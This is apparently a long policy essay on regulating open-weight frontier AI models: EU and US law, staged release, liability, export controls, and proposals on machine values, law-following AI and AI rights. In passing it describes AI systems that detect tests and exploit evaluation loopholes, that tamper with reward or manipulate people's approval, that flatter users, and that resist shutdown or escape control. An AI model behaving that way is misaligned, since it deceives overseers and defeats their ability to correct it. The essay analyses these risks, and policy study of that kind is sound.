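The European Union's AI Act has looser rules for open models than for closed ones, up to a limit. A developer qualifies for the looser rules if it publishes the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It then doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies building on their models, and a developer based outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission interprets the Act as excluding licences that forbid commercial use or cap the number of users.

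The leniency ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. American laws mostly apply from 10²⁶ operations, a threshold fewer open models reach. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters at a time, so its main training run would have passed the European limit after about 16 trillion tokens, close to the number used to train several leading open models in 2024 and 2025. It would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to pass the American limit.

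Only the Commission can enforce these rules, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, and it can ask them to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling published weights would do little more than ask the public to stop using them. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that developers struggle to monitor open models after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to companies that will build on the model.

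California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report before deploying such a model, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of deployment includes letting other people modify or copy the model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The law does not let the state block a release. By ChinaTalk's account, no Chinese model has been trained with that many operations, in which case California's law does not cover the strongest open models. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident,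 compared with 15 days in California.

The White House scheme doesn't cover Chinese developers either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The September accord is also voluntary, and all its industry signatories head American companies, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). American officials can test Kimi K3 or GLM once these models are available, as CAISI has done, but the scheme gives them no say in whether Moonshot or Z.ai releases a model.

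China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness" in a speech in July 2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading this as a promise. Openness was the first of Xi's four points on AI, but the second was about risk, security and control, and he closed by urging better protection against loss of control. Webster thinks the Chinese government can stop any company from releasing weights and has not decided when it would. He thinks hacking that threatens Chinese interests might push it to act, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because identity checks and surveillance already let officials trace people who try to reach a large audience online. The draft export controls of October fit his reading, because they would let officials refuse licences that the commerce ministry has promised to grant for open-source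 work.

### Three federal bills

No federal law governs the release of frontier models in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The bills differ in how they would affect a developer that wants to publish its weights.

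| Bill | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations assess the developer; no binding federal safety standards | The government could order the developer to stop distributing the model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The developer needs approval, and independent organisations do the testing | Withdrawing approval would not affect existing copies |
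| SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members | Government evaluators inside the company test the model against federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The developer is liable for unintended actions its model takes against other people |

The last column is an inference from how each bill works in general. The FRONTIER Act would require the least of anyone releasing a model. Its July version would have required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information and report incidents, with audits starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fines ran up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. A developer could have met every requirement and still released a dangerous model,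 unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order in time.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would restrict publishers most, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into building them. The bill aims to provide "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", as Sara Jacobs puts it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by her office. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues object that most of the rest would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, its testing rules would begin around the middle of 2028. If open models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now, people will be able to download the equivalent of today's closed frontier models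 by the summer of 2027, about a year earlier.

Congress could settle whether publishing a model counts as releasing it. A 2025 bill would define deployment to include open-source release, and bar deployment unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January they will decide which of these bills advance.

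Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act in September. The bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, as The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A warning might steer an American hospital towards an American model, but it would not deter someone who chose a Chinese model because its safeguards were easy to remove.

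### Stricter limits for open models

If regulators test models before publication, they have to decide how much danger to allow. Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, and they judge a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment: where and how people run the model | The developer's own service, under its rules | Anywhere, mostly out of the developer's sight |
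| Threat source: who or what could cause harm | Mainly customers, whom the developer can refuse | Everyone from casual users to groups as well equipped as a developer |
| Enabling capability: which harmful acts the model makes possible | What the model does with its safeguards on | The most a well-resourced attacker could get from it by retraining |
| Societal resilience: how well people can withstand the harm | Existing defences | Existing defences, plus any that people build with the weights |

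A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. For example, releasing a model that helps people design dangerous DNA sequences might be acceptable in a country where every DNA company screens its orders, but not in one where none do.

The difference between the two limits could be large. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop nine out of ten dangerous requests, and harm is proportional to the help attackers get. An open-weight model without working safeguards would do the same harm if it were only a tenth as helpful to attackers. The four kinds of attacker in the framework also help one another. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which a casual user can then run without any skill, so the risk from all four kinds depends on the team's ability.

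The framework sorts models into three zones. Green models can be published immediately, yellow ones need a restricted or gradual release, and red ones have to wait. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the only remedy is to strengthen everyone's defences.

Tse's group recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and does not set a test for each, so a regulator has no number to enforce and a company has plenty of room to argue that its own model is green. Published weights also reach every country, and countries differ in resilience. A limit suited to Britain could be too high for a country with weaker hospitals and computer security, so the limit would have to suit the least prepared country.

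The framework's advice on how closely to examine a release has a similar weakness. Under this advice, models ahead of the closed frontier should get the most scrutiny, and models well behind it only light checks. If every open model stays six months behind, developers could keep asking for lighter checks even as the models become dangerous in absolute terms. The framework partly corrects for this with its advice that developers periodically review whether small increases have added up.

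### Releasing a model in stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could help attackers as well as defenders. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, including through a programming interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar general policy, in which each step towards openness depends on evidence that the developer can control the risks.

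A law could make such stages compulsory, but the stage that allows downloads only to approved researchers is hard to enforce, because any one of them could leak the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model on those terms, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Letting researchers examine the model only on the developer's computers would be safer, though it would limit what they could change.

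How much time a delay gives defenders also depends on other publishers. If American developers must wait eight months after a closed model of similar ability appears, and a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent after five, defenders get five months. The American developers lose customers for the other three months without making anyone safer. More generally, Özcan and colleagues point out that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish can be released by another after minimal evaluation. A delay that every large publisher observes would be more useful than a longer one in a single country.

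### Who pays for harm

Liability could restrain publishers even without an approval system, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But several people usually stand between the developer and the victim. For example, a company might publish a model, a stranger using a false name might remove its safeguards and post the result, and a criminal might use that version to break into a clinic's records.

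Suppose an anonymous stranger removes an open model's safeguards and a criminal uses the model to harm a clinic. The clinic can sue the criminal if the police find them. Ball, an American policy analyst who drafted a model statute in 2025, would treat whoever fine-tunes the weights as the developer of the changed model. This is fair to the original company and works well when an identifiable business changed the model, but here it would make the anonymous stranger responsible. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who changes a general-purpose model as its provider mainly when the change used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the stranger would not count as the provider.

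The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for the unintended actions of their models. A model that attacked a clinic on its own initiative would clearly be covered. A break-in by a criminal using the model might not be, since the criminal intended it. Much would depend on how Congress defined "unintended" and whether developers stayed liable after strangers changed their models. A publisher can't escape the clinic's claim by writing "no warranty" in its licence, because the clinic never agreed to the licence. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese military used Meta's open models even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

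Even if the law made the original developer responsible, the clinic would have to prove that the model made a difference. In the invented example of 1,000 attempted break-ins a year, a new open-weight model raised the number that succeeded from 20 to 25, each causing $1 million of harm. Each victim could show only a 20 per cent chance that its break-in would have failed without the model. Civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent, so all 25 victims would lose and the developer would pay nothing for the additional $5 million of harm.

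A court that charged the developer 20 per cent of each loss would collect exactly $5 million. California's Supreme Court took a comparable approach in 1980, when it let people harmed before birth by the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers according to market share, because victims could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Applying this to AI would require estimating how much each model increased the success of attacks, and experts would disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about marginal risk.

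A law could also make companies that host weights liable if they keep offering a version after a warning that somebody built it for crime, much as copyright law does with pirated films. Courts can reach these companies because they are few, known, and able to pay. Strict liability for the original developer would frighten a university more than a company with a large legal budget, so the most open releases, such as K2-Horizon, might be the first to disappear.

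### Export controls on weights and on chips

Export licences can control model weights only until the weights are published. The Biden administration accepted this in January 2025, when it issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted open models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. China's draft also covers the decision to publish. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

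In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese AI developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, and members of Congress want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also shows that the policy has been unsteady. By May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Officials also suspected a Singapore-based data centre company of smuggling but did not add it to a trade blacklist until late November.

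Chip controls can make training slower and more expensive, but they may also give Chinese developers more reason to publish their models. Webster observes that Chinese companies are too short of chips to serve all their users while training new models. A company in that position loses little by letting others run its model on their own machines, and it gains attention, staff and investors.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

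The conservative Manhattan Institute worries that restricting American publishers of open models would leave Chinese ones to dominate. American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which can prohibit agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft of their models. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that any laboratory using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

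A regular release schedule matters because developers choose models they expect someone to keep improving. American open releases are occasional and voluntary, and the leading laboratories do not release even their older models, partly because they fear rivals will train new models on the outputs of those models. Regular American releases would also let hosting companies compete on price, and low prices are much of the appeal of Chinese models.

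The institute's security argument draws on a 2025 CAISI evaluation. When evaluators used common techniques for tricking models, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. This is good evidence that American models protect ordinary users better, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would retrain either kind of model. The fairest comparison in the evaluation is with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which matched or beat every DeepSeek model at resisting attempts to hijack it, so openness does not in itself make a model easy to hijack.

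The institute concedes that few models would suit the scheme. A release has to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish even with its safeguards removed, and not expose the laboratory's trade secrets. To be more capable than the Chinese models, it would have to trail the best closed models by less than they do. If closed models reached a dangerous level in some field in January, then by summer any model good enough to compete with the Chinese ones would be too dangerous to publish. The evaluator would have to reject every useful release, so Congress would need to decide in advance whether the laboratories would keep their antitrust protection in that case.

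The safe harbour could also let developers agree to slow down together, which they need permission to do. Protection limited to theft and security threats would not cover such an agreement. If Congress granted wider protection, it would have to watch that companies did not use it to fix prices or shut out newcomers.

### Whether a ban can hold

Most of these designs restrict publishers, who can move abroad or lose customers to publishers already there. Goertzel and Pitt made the general argument in 2012 when discussing bans on AGI research. They distinguished between bans imposed before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", their term for an achievement that makes the public and politicians think human-level AI is close.

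Before that moment, they thought, a ban would fail because ordinary AI was too useful and nobody could say where it ended and general intelligence began. They asked whether a government would stop a hedge fund's programmer from installing a better learning algorithm, or limit the intelligence of characters in video games. After it, they expected some countries to ban the research while others hurried ahead, faster than diplomats could negotiate. Cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A widely broken ban could be worse than none, because it would move the work from cooperative countries to "rogue nations" that cared less about safety.

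Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. Companies that violated it could be broken up and their executives imprisoned, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. TechRadar raises the same problem with definitions as Goertzel and Pitt, since regulators would have to decide how much improvement across many abilities is too much.

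Goertzel and Pitt's argument is stronger against a ban on research than against a ban on publishing, because a laboratory can do research in secret, while a company that wants the public to use its model has to announce it. Legislators have also drawn a line of the kind they thought impossible, by counting the operations used in training. This measure is crude because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit.

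The prediction that development would move abroad has partly come true without a ban, since most strong open-weight models are already Chinese. An American ban on publishing such models would mostly reduce Americans' share of them. The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear a model that helps anyone attack its networks or make a virus, and it can stop its companies from publishing. If the two governments agreed on a limit, it would cover every developer of the strongest open models except a few, such as Mistral in France and the university in Abu Dhabi. But Goertzel and Pitt were right that such agreements come slowly, even for nuclear weapons.

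Without an agreement, a government can still regulate the companies that run foreign models inside its borders. The Manhattan Institute points out that Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms can host Chinese models for their customers. Few people can afford the hardware for a model the size of Kimi K3, so most users have to go through a host. A law could require hosts to keep safeguards switched on, check who their largest customers are, and shut down a model that goes wrong. This would restore much of the control lost when a model is published, whether the model is foreign or domestic.

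Laws that require hosts to monitor their customers take away some of the privacy and independence that open weights were meant to provide. They do not affect a criminal group that owns a dozen suitable chips, and they become less effective as models of a given ability need less hardware.

### A model more capable than any today

| Design | If the publisher is abroad | If the model surpasses people in general |
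|---|---|---|
| Testing before publication | Fails unless the other government tests too | Works only if the model cannot fool its examiners |
| Staged or delayed release | Lasts as long as the quickest publisher waits | Works if defenders have a safe model of similar strength and enough time |
| Liability | Reaches hosts and business users at home | Cannot compensate for a catastrophe |
| Licences for exporting weights | Depends on the other government | Work only before publication |
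| Limits on chips and training | Work while a few allied countries control the supply | Work while training needs enormous compute |
| Antitrust trade | Offers users a domestic alternative | Fails once every useful model is too dangerous to publish |

Liability is the first legal safeguard to weaken as the possible harm from a released model grows. A company could pay for a clinic's stolen records but not for a pandemic, and if an AI escaped human control, there might be no court left to hear the claim. Requiring publishers to buy insurance would help only up to the largest loss that insurers would cover.

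Testing before publication is reliable only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly tell tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Regulators could also make ordinary mistakes. If they wrongly approve one model in a hundred, the chance of at least one dangerous approval among fifty is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. A regulator can correct such a mistake in a closed model if it notices in time, but it cannot recall published weights, so the acceptable error rate has to fall as the possible harm grows.

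Limits on training avoid both problems, because officials can enforce them without predicting how a finished machine will behave. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities, or on the inputs to development, are the clearest example in current proposals. They work only if training stays expensive enough for officials to detect, as it was for every frontier model in 2026. A superintelligent machine might design a much cheaper way to train its successors. If the machine's developer had published it, anyone with a copy could do the same.

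## Legal conditions on what machines value

Release laws control who can get a powerful machine and when. Hibbard also wanted a law on what such a machine must value, which he set out in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008). Following the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, he used "social contract" to mean the laws, morals and conventions that let people cooperate while they compete.

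### Why very unequal minds would have unequal rights

Hibbard argued that the present contract rests on three assumptions that people rarely question.

1. People are about equally intelligent. By 2008 computers could match the chess skill that set Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but not the language and movement skills he shared with everyone. People rely on this assumption when they say that economic competition gives everyone an equal opportunity.
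2. People have much the same motives. Tax codes, for example, depend on guesses about what people want.
3. People have limited and roughly equal lifespans. Governments can therefore promise pensions for life, and they expect inheritance taxes to keep family fortunes from growing forever.

Superintelligent machines and enhanced brains would make all three false. Hibbard measured the gap in intelligence by how many people a mind can know well. A human can know about 200, while a large server might one day know billions and predict how nearly all of them will vote and spend. A rich person who bought a far better brain and lived indefinitely could come to own most of the world. Companies could also build minds that want only profit and lack the compassion that restrains most people.

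He thought the law would respond by giving different minds different rights, because it already does. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional. Many courts excuse defendants who could not understand that they were doing wrong. Children have a separate legal system, and animals have a very different legal status from people. In the first half of the twentieth century, officials in the United States and other countries forcibly sterilised people they considered mentally deficient.

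These precedents show that unequal rights are possible, but Hibbard went too far in calling them certain. The law also ignores large differences in ability, since a professor and someone who never finished school have one vote each. A society could give full rights to everyone with at least ordinary human intelligence. Hibbard's point about power is stronger. If only the most intelligent minds can follow political debates, they will make the decisions, as adults do for children, whatever legal rights everyone else has.

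### The rule and how it would work

Under Hibbard's rule, a mind may greatly exceed human intelligence only if it cares about the "long-term life satisfaction" of every other intelligent mind. He preferred a rule about motives to a list of forbidden acts because such lists are ambiguous and a smarter mind could find ways around them, while a machine that wants people to be satisfied has no reason to try.

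The rule also covers people who enhance themselves. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard proposed that anyone who moved their mind into a superior machine brain should have to accept changed values. Many people would object to a government rewriting their motives, but under his proposal they could keep their natural minds instead.

He let people judge their own well-being, since a formula written by experts would leave them less freedom. But he wanted the machine to aim for lasting satisfaction, which requires giving heavy weight to the future. For example, a drug might raise someone's satisfaction to 1 this year and leave it at 0.3 for the next nine, while an ordinary life would give 0.6 in each of the ten years. If the machine gives each year half the weight of the year before, the drug scores 1.30 and the ordinary life 1.20. If it cuts the weight by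 only 5 per cent a year, the drug scores 3.1 and the ordinary life 4.8.

Hibbard also wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness, so that machines would help those who need it most. He gave no formula in 2008, but in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he asked for a function that gives more credit for raising a low score than for raising a high one by the same amount. The square root is one such function. The dead count as maximally unhappy, so a machine cannot improve its results by letting miserable people die.

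Suppose that a machine must choose among three futures for Ana, Ben and Carol, who has a painful illness.

| Future | Ana | Ben | Carol | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most resources go to Ana and Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Carol's care comes first | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Carol dies and the others share her resources | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

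With the plain average, the machine chooses Carol's death, because Ana and Ben together gain 0.12 and she loses 0.1. With square roots, it puts her care first. If it left the dead out of the calculation, it would choose her death under either rule, scoring 0.96 or 0.98.

Under Hibbard's rule about the dead, a death is only as bad as the loss of whatever satisfaction the person had, which for an unhappy person is not much. The rule therefore doesn't always make machines avoid death, though Hibbard expected it to. The extra weight on unhappiness protects Carol when only Ana and Ben stand to gain, but if 11 people stood to gain as they do, the square-root average would also favour her death. In practice, people might rate a future lower if they knew that a neighbour had died for their benefit, and the machine would have to count that too.

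In 2005 Hibbard had favoured a stricter principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which the machine would raise the satisfaction of the least happy person. This would protect Carol no matter how many other people stood to gain. But Hibbard recognised that the machine might then devote all its effort to one person whom nothing could console. He later wrote that how well minorities are protected would depend on the function people chose.

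His last provision limits how much compute a machine may acquire. A machine that values accurate predictions would have reason to keep adding computers and might take resources that people need. Hibbard would let it expand only when it predicted a net gain in other people's happiness. Since the machine makes that prediction itself, the provision depends on the machine's values and honesty.

### Signs of happiness without the happiness

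The rule requires a machine to recognise satisfaction. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine might satisfy this motive by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a picture from a person.

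Yudkowsky responded with two arguments in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. The first is that training examples can fit more than one concept. Examples of smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats fit both "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile". They include no tiny molecular smiles, so they don't settle whether those count. Network A in the boiler alarm failed in the same way, because its training examples included no reading of 2.

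His other argument assumes, in Hibbard's favor, that the machine can detect human smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is strong enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard's reply about intelligence does not address this, because the machine could understand the difference between a forced smile and a happy one and still have no reason to care. A mild version of the problem has already occurred with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of flattery that does them no good.

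In 2004 Hibbard suggested letting people's agreement correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then manufacture signs of agreement. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his rule, including its 2008 form, was flawed because a machine would get the best results by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the dispute over smiling faces moot.

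His 2014 book describes a design meant to avoid the flaw.

1. One system observes people for a time and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person. It does not act. Separate assistants talk with one person each, so none of them learns how society as a whole works.
2. A second system uses the model to predict the futures its possible actions would bring about.
3. It shows each future to its model of each person as that person is now, and the modelled person gives it a score from 0 to 1.
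4. It combines the scores and chooses the actions with the best expected results over time.

If the machine operated on everyone so that they were always content, the altered people would give that future a score of 1. But people as they are today would score it low, so the machine gains nothing by altering them. For a similar reason, Hibbard counted only people alive now, which removes any motive to create new people who are easy to please.

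The design closes the loophole Hibbard had admitted, but leaves other difficulties. People's values change, and he did not want machines to enforce today's values forever, just as people today would not want the prejudices of past centuries enforced on them. The machine therefore has to relearn everyone's values regularly. No computer could solve his equations exactly, so builders would have to approximate them. The modelled people judge each future after a short simulated visit, so a machine that searches enough futures may find some that seem wonderful on a visit but are terrible to live in. This is a new form of Yudkowsky's objection.

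*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes agents that treat a reward as evidence about what they should value and do not try to maximise the reward. Constraining the agents' actions removes their incentive to tamper with the reward signal.

Hibbard called his design "collectivist and intrusive" and said it did not suit his somewhat libertarian instincts. It also conflicts with open publication, because a machine that can predict how each person would judge any future has learned a great deal about their private lives. Anyone who downloaded its weights could question it about their neighbours. Hibbard suggested that people might be allowed to opt out, but the machine would not count the values of those who opted out completely, so they would have to rely on other people's compassion. A developer could publish the design and training method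 without the learned weights, but outsiders would then lose their best means of checking the result.

### Retraining a public design

Changing only the weights a machine gives to people could make one built to value everyone serve a single person. In the 2014 book, Hibbard showed that a private system could replace his equal average with unequal weights, perhaps in proportion to how many shares in the system each person owned. If Ana had all the weight, the machine would prefer a future in which Carol died and Ana scored 0.96 to one in which all three people scored 0.6.

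Nobody can simply edit such a list in a neural network, but further training can have a similar effect. When Betley's team trained GPT-4o further on only 6,000 examples of insecure code, some of its answers became malicious. If a developer publishes the weights of a machine that meets Hibbard's condition, anyone with enough hardware can try to train a copy that does not. The state could punish people who did this only if it could find them.

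Hibbard expected governments to notice secret AI projects by the resources they use, which is reasonable for a project that starts from scratch. The table compares such a project with retraining a published model the size of Kimi K3.

| | Training a frontier model from scratch | Retraining a published model on a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 10²⁶ | About 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Nvidia H200 chips | About 43,000 for three months | 16 for a day and a half |
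| Electrical power | About 60 megawatts, enough for a small city | About 22 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars |

The estimates assume that each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. They also assume a retraining method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the model still fits in the chips' memory. Even if retraining took a hundred times as much computation, a search for unusual power use would not detect it.

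In his 2005 essay, Hibbard also expected that a superintelligence would need long contact with people to learn, and that this contact would be hard to conceal. But a finished set of weights already contains most of what the machine has learned, so a secret project that starts from published weights can skip most of this stage.

In the same essay, Hibbard conceded that a government ban would become easier to evade as technology advanced. He argued that regulated superintelligent machines would be effective at detecting outlaw technology, so governments should support their development and help them outcompete illegal machines. Regulated machines might recognise a retrained copy by its actions, such as breaking into networks or flooding a country with propaganda. To find it before it acted, they would have to monitor private computers, as in the surveillance state that Hibbard feared.

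His answer therefore works against large projects, but it works against retrained copies of a published model only if the regulated machines are stronger. They could stay stronger if developers published each model only after they had a much better one.

Even a developer who wants to obey a rule about what an AI values would struggle to prove compliance, because the training data and scoring rules do not determine what a network has learned. In practice, regulators would have to enforce a rule about training methods and test results instead.

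### Machines that obey the law

Some legal scholars would avoid the problem of measuring happiness by building AI to follow existing law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that can do computer tasks, and so could commit crimes with a computer, as well as human experts can. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that under their proposal such an agent would refuse illegal acts even when these served its principal. The argument comes from the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law whatever the employer orders. Without that duty, an employer could profit from an agent's crimes while other people suffered the harm.

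This design addresses Hibbard's fear that a ruler with robot soldiers would no longer need citizens' cooperation. Human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and law-following machines could be built to do the same. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that governments should verify that AI agents will follow the law before giving them any government powers. The requirement could work even with open models, because an agency can test the copy it installs, but it would not affect a copy that a criminal runs at home.

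Hibbard doubted that written rules could guide superintelligent machines, since people would have to resolve each ambiguity case by case. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system. Existing laws also mostly do not anticipate acts that are harmless when one person does them but may be harmful when billions of agents do them at superhuman speed. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay, therefore asks AI to follow a defined set of laws rather than every law. Even so, a machine that obeys the law can do harm if the law is bad. A government that had seized power could legalise what it wanted, whereas a machine that met Hibbard's condition would still count the resulting suffering.

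The two conditions could work together, with the law limiting what the machine does and concern for everyone's satisfaction guiding its choices within those limits. Neither is likely to arise without deliberate effort. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to expect the legal order to adapt to superintelligence on its own. It also notes that society has not rejected autonomous agents, although some had predicted it would do so for lack of credible ways to make them safe.

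### Legal rights for machines

Hibbard's rule and the law-following proposal both assume that developers can make a machine want what they intend. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the possibility that developers cannot do this, and expect human-level AI systems to have their own goals by default. They argue that people and such systems would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

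Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 5 if both keep the peace. If only one attacks, it gets 7 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 2. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (7 rather than 5) or attacks (2 rather than 0), so both attack and end up with 2. A right for AI not to suffer needless harm, like the protections some animals have, would barely change these payoffs, so it would have little effect.

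Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems be allowed to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain injuries, as companies and countries can. Suppose these rights lead to trade worth an extra 1 a year to each side while peace lasts. After three years, trade has raised the value of peace to each side from 5 to 8, more than the 7 from a first strike. Each side now prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it, but the rights don't guarantee peace, because attacking is still the better reply to an attack.

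The argument is weaker for superintelligent machines than for machines at human level. If machines do every job better than people, the land and energy that people use may be worth more to the machines than anything people can sell them. Published models raise a different problem, because a contract needs an identifiable party. If a thousand people run copies of the same model, it is unclear which copy owns the property, and a person who retrains their copy may change its goals or make it give its money away.

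Some American states have instead barred legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and their statutes would rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal there unless legislators changed them. Denying personhood stops companies from blaming a machine that has no money to pay its victims, but it does little to restrain what the machine does. It may also be possible to evade, since the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets people set up a company that an AI system controls.

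### Values that developers write for themselves

Developers already write down the values they want their models to have. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

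The draft includes a duty to accept shutdown, which Hibbard's rule lacks. This duty lets people correct a machine whose values turn out to be wrong. Under Hibbard's rule, a machine that valued everyone's life satisfaction might resist shutdown if it predicted that people would be worse off without it. But the benefit of obedience depends on who is in control, and anyone who downloads a model controls that copy. Hibbard's rule would at least give the machine a reason to refuse a cruel owner.

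No law requires Microsoft to keep its code, and the company can rewrite it at any time. If it told customers that its models followed the code when they did not, regulators might be able to treat that as deception, as they did with Volkswagen's claims about clean diesel. That would punish the false claim without requiring the models to have good values.

In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, Cox (2015) drafted an American law on the values built into AI. Anyone seeking federal money to develop new AI systems would have to describe the values they planned to build in and how they would check the result, then report at the end whether the description had proved accurate. The law would not prescribe which values to choose. Each funding agency would also have to spend at least 1 per cent of its AI research money on studying the ethics of AI. Cox took environmental impact statements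 as a model because they make the government consider a project's effects in public without dictating its decision.

Cox's bill would not cover the companies that now build frontier models mostly with private money. A similar duty could apply to any developer that wants to publish a powerful model. It would suit open models well, because outsiders could run the published weights and test them against the stated values. But they would be testing only the developer's version, and anyone who retrained a copy could ignore the stated values.

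## Wages, prices and profits when the model is free

A machine that met every legal condition on its values could still take over people's work. Hibbard's second premise was that machines better than people at every job would leave everyone unemployed and make their owners rich. The unemployment claim is doubtful, because people can keep a job without being the best at it. His fear that most people would be unable to support themselves is better founded.

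### Comparative advantage

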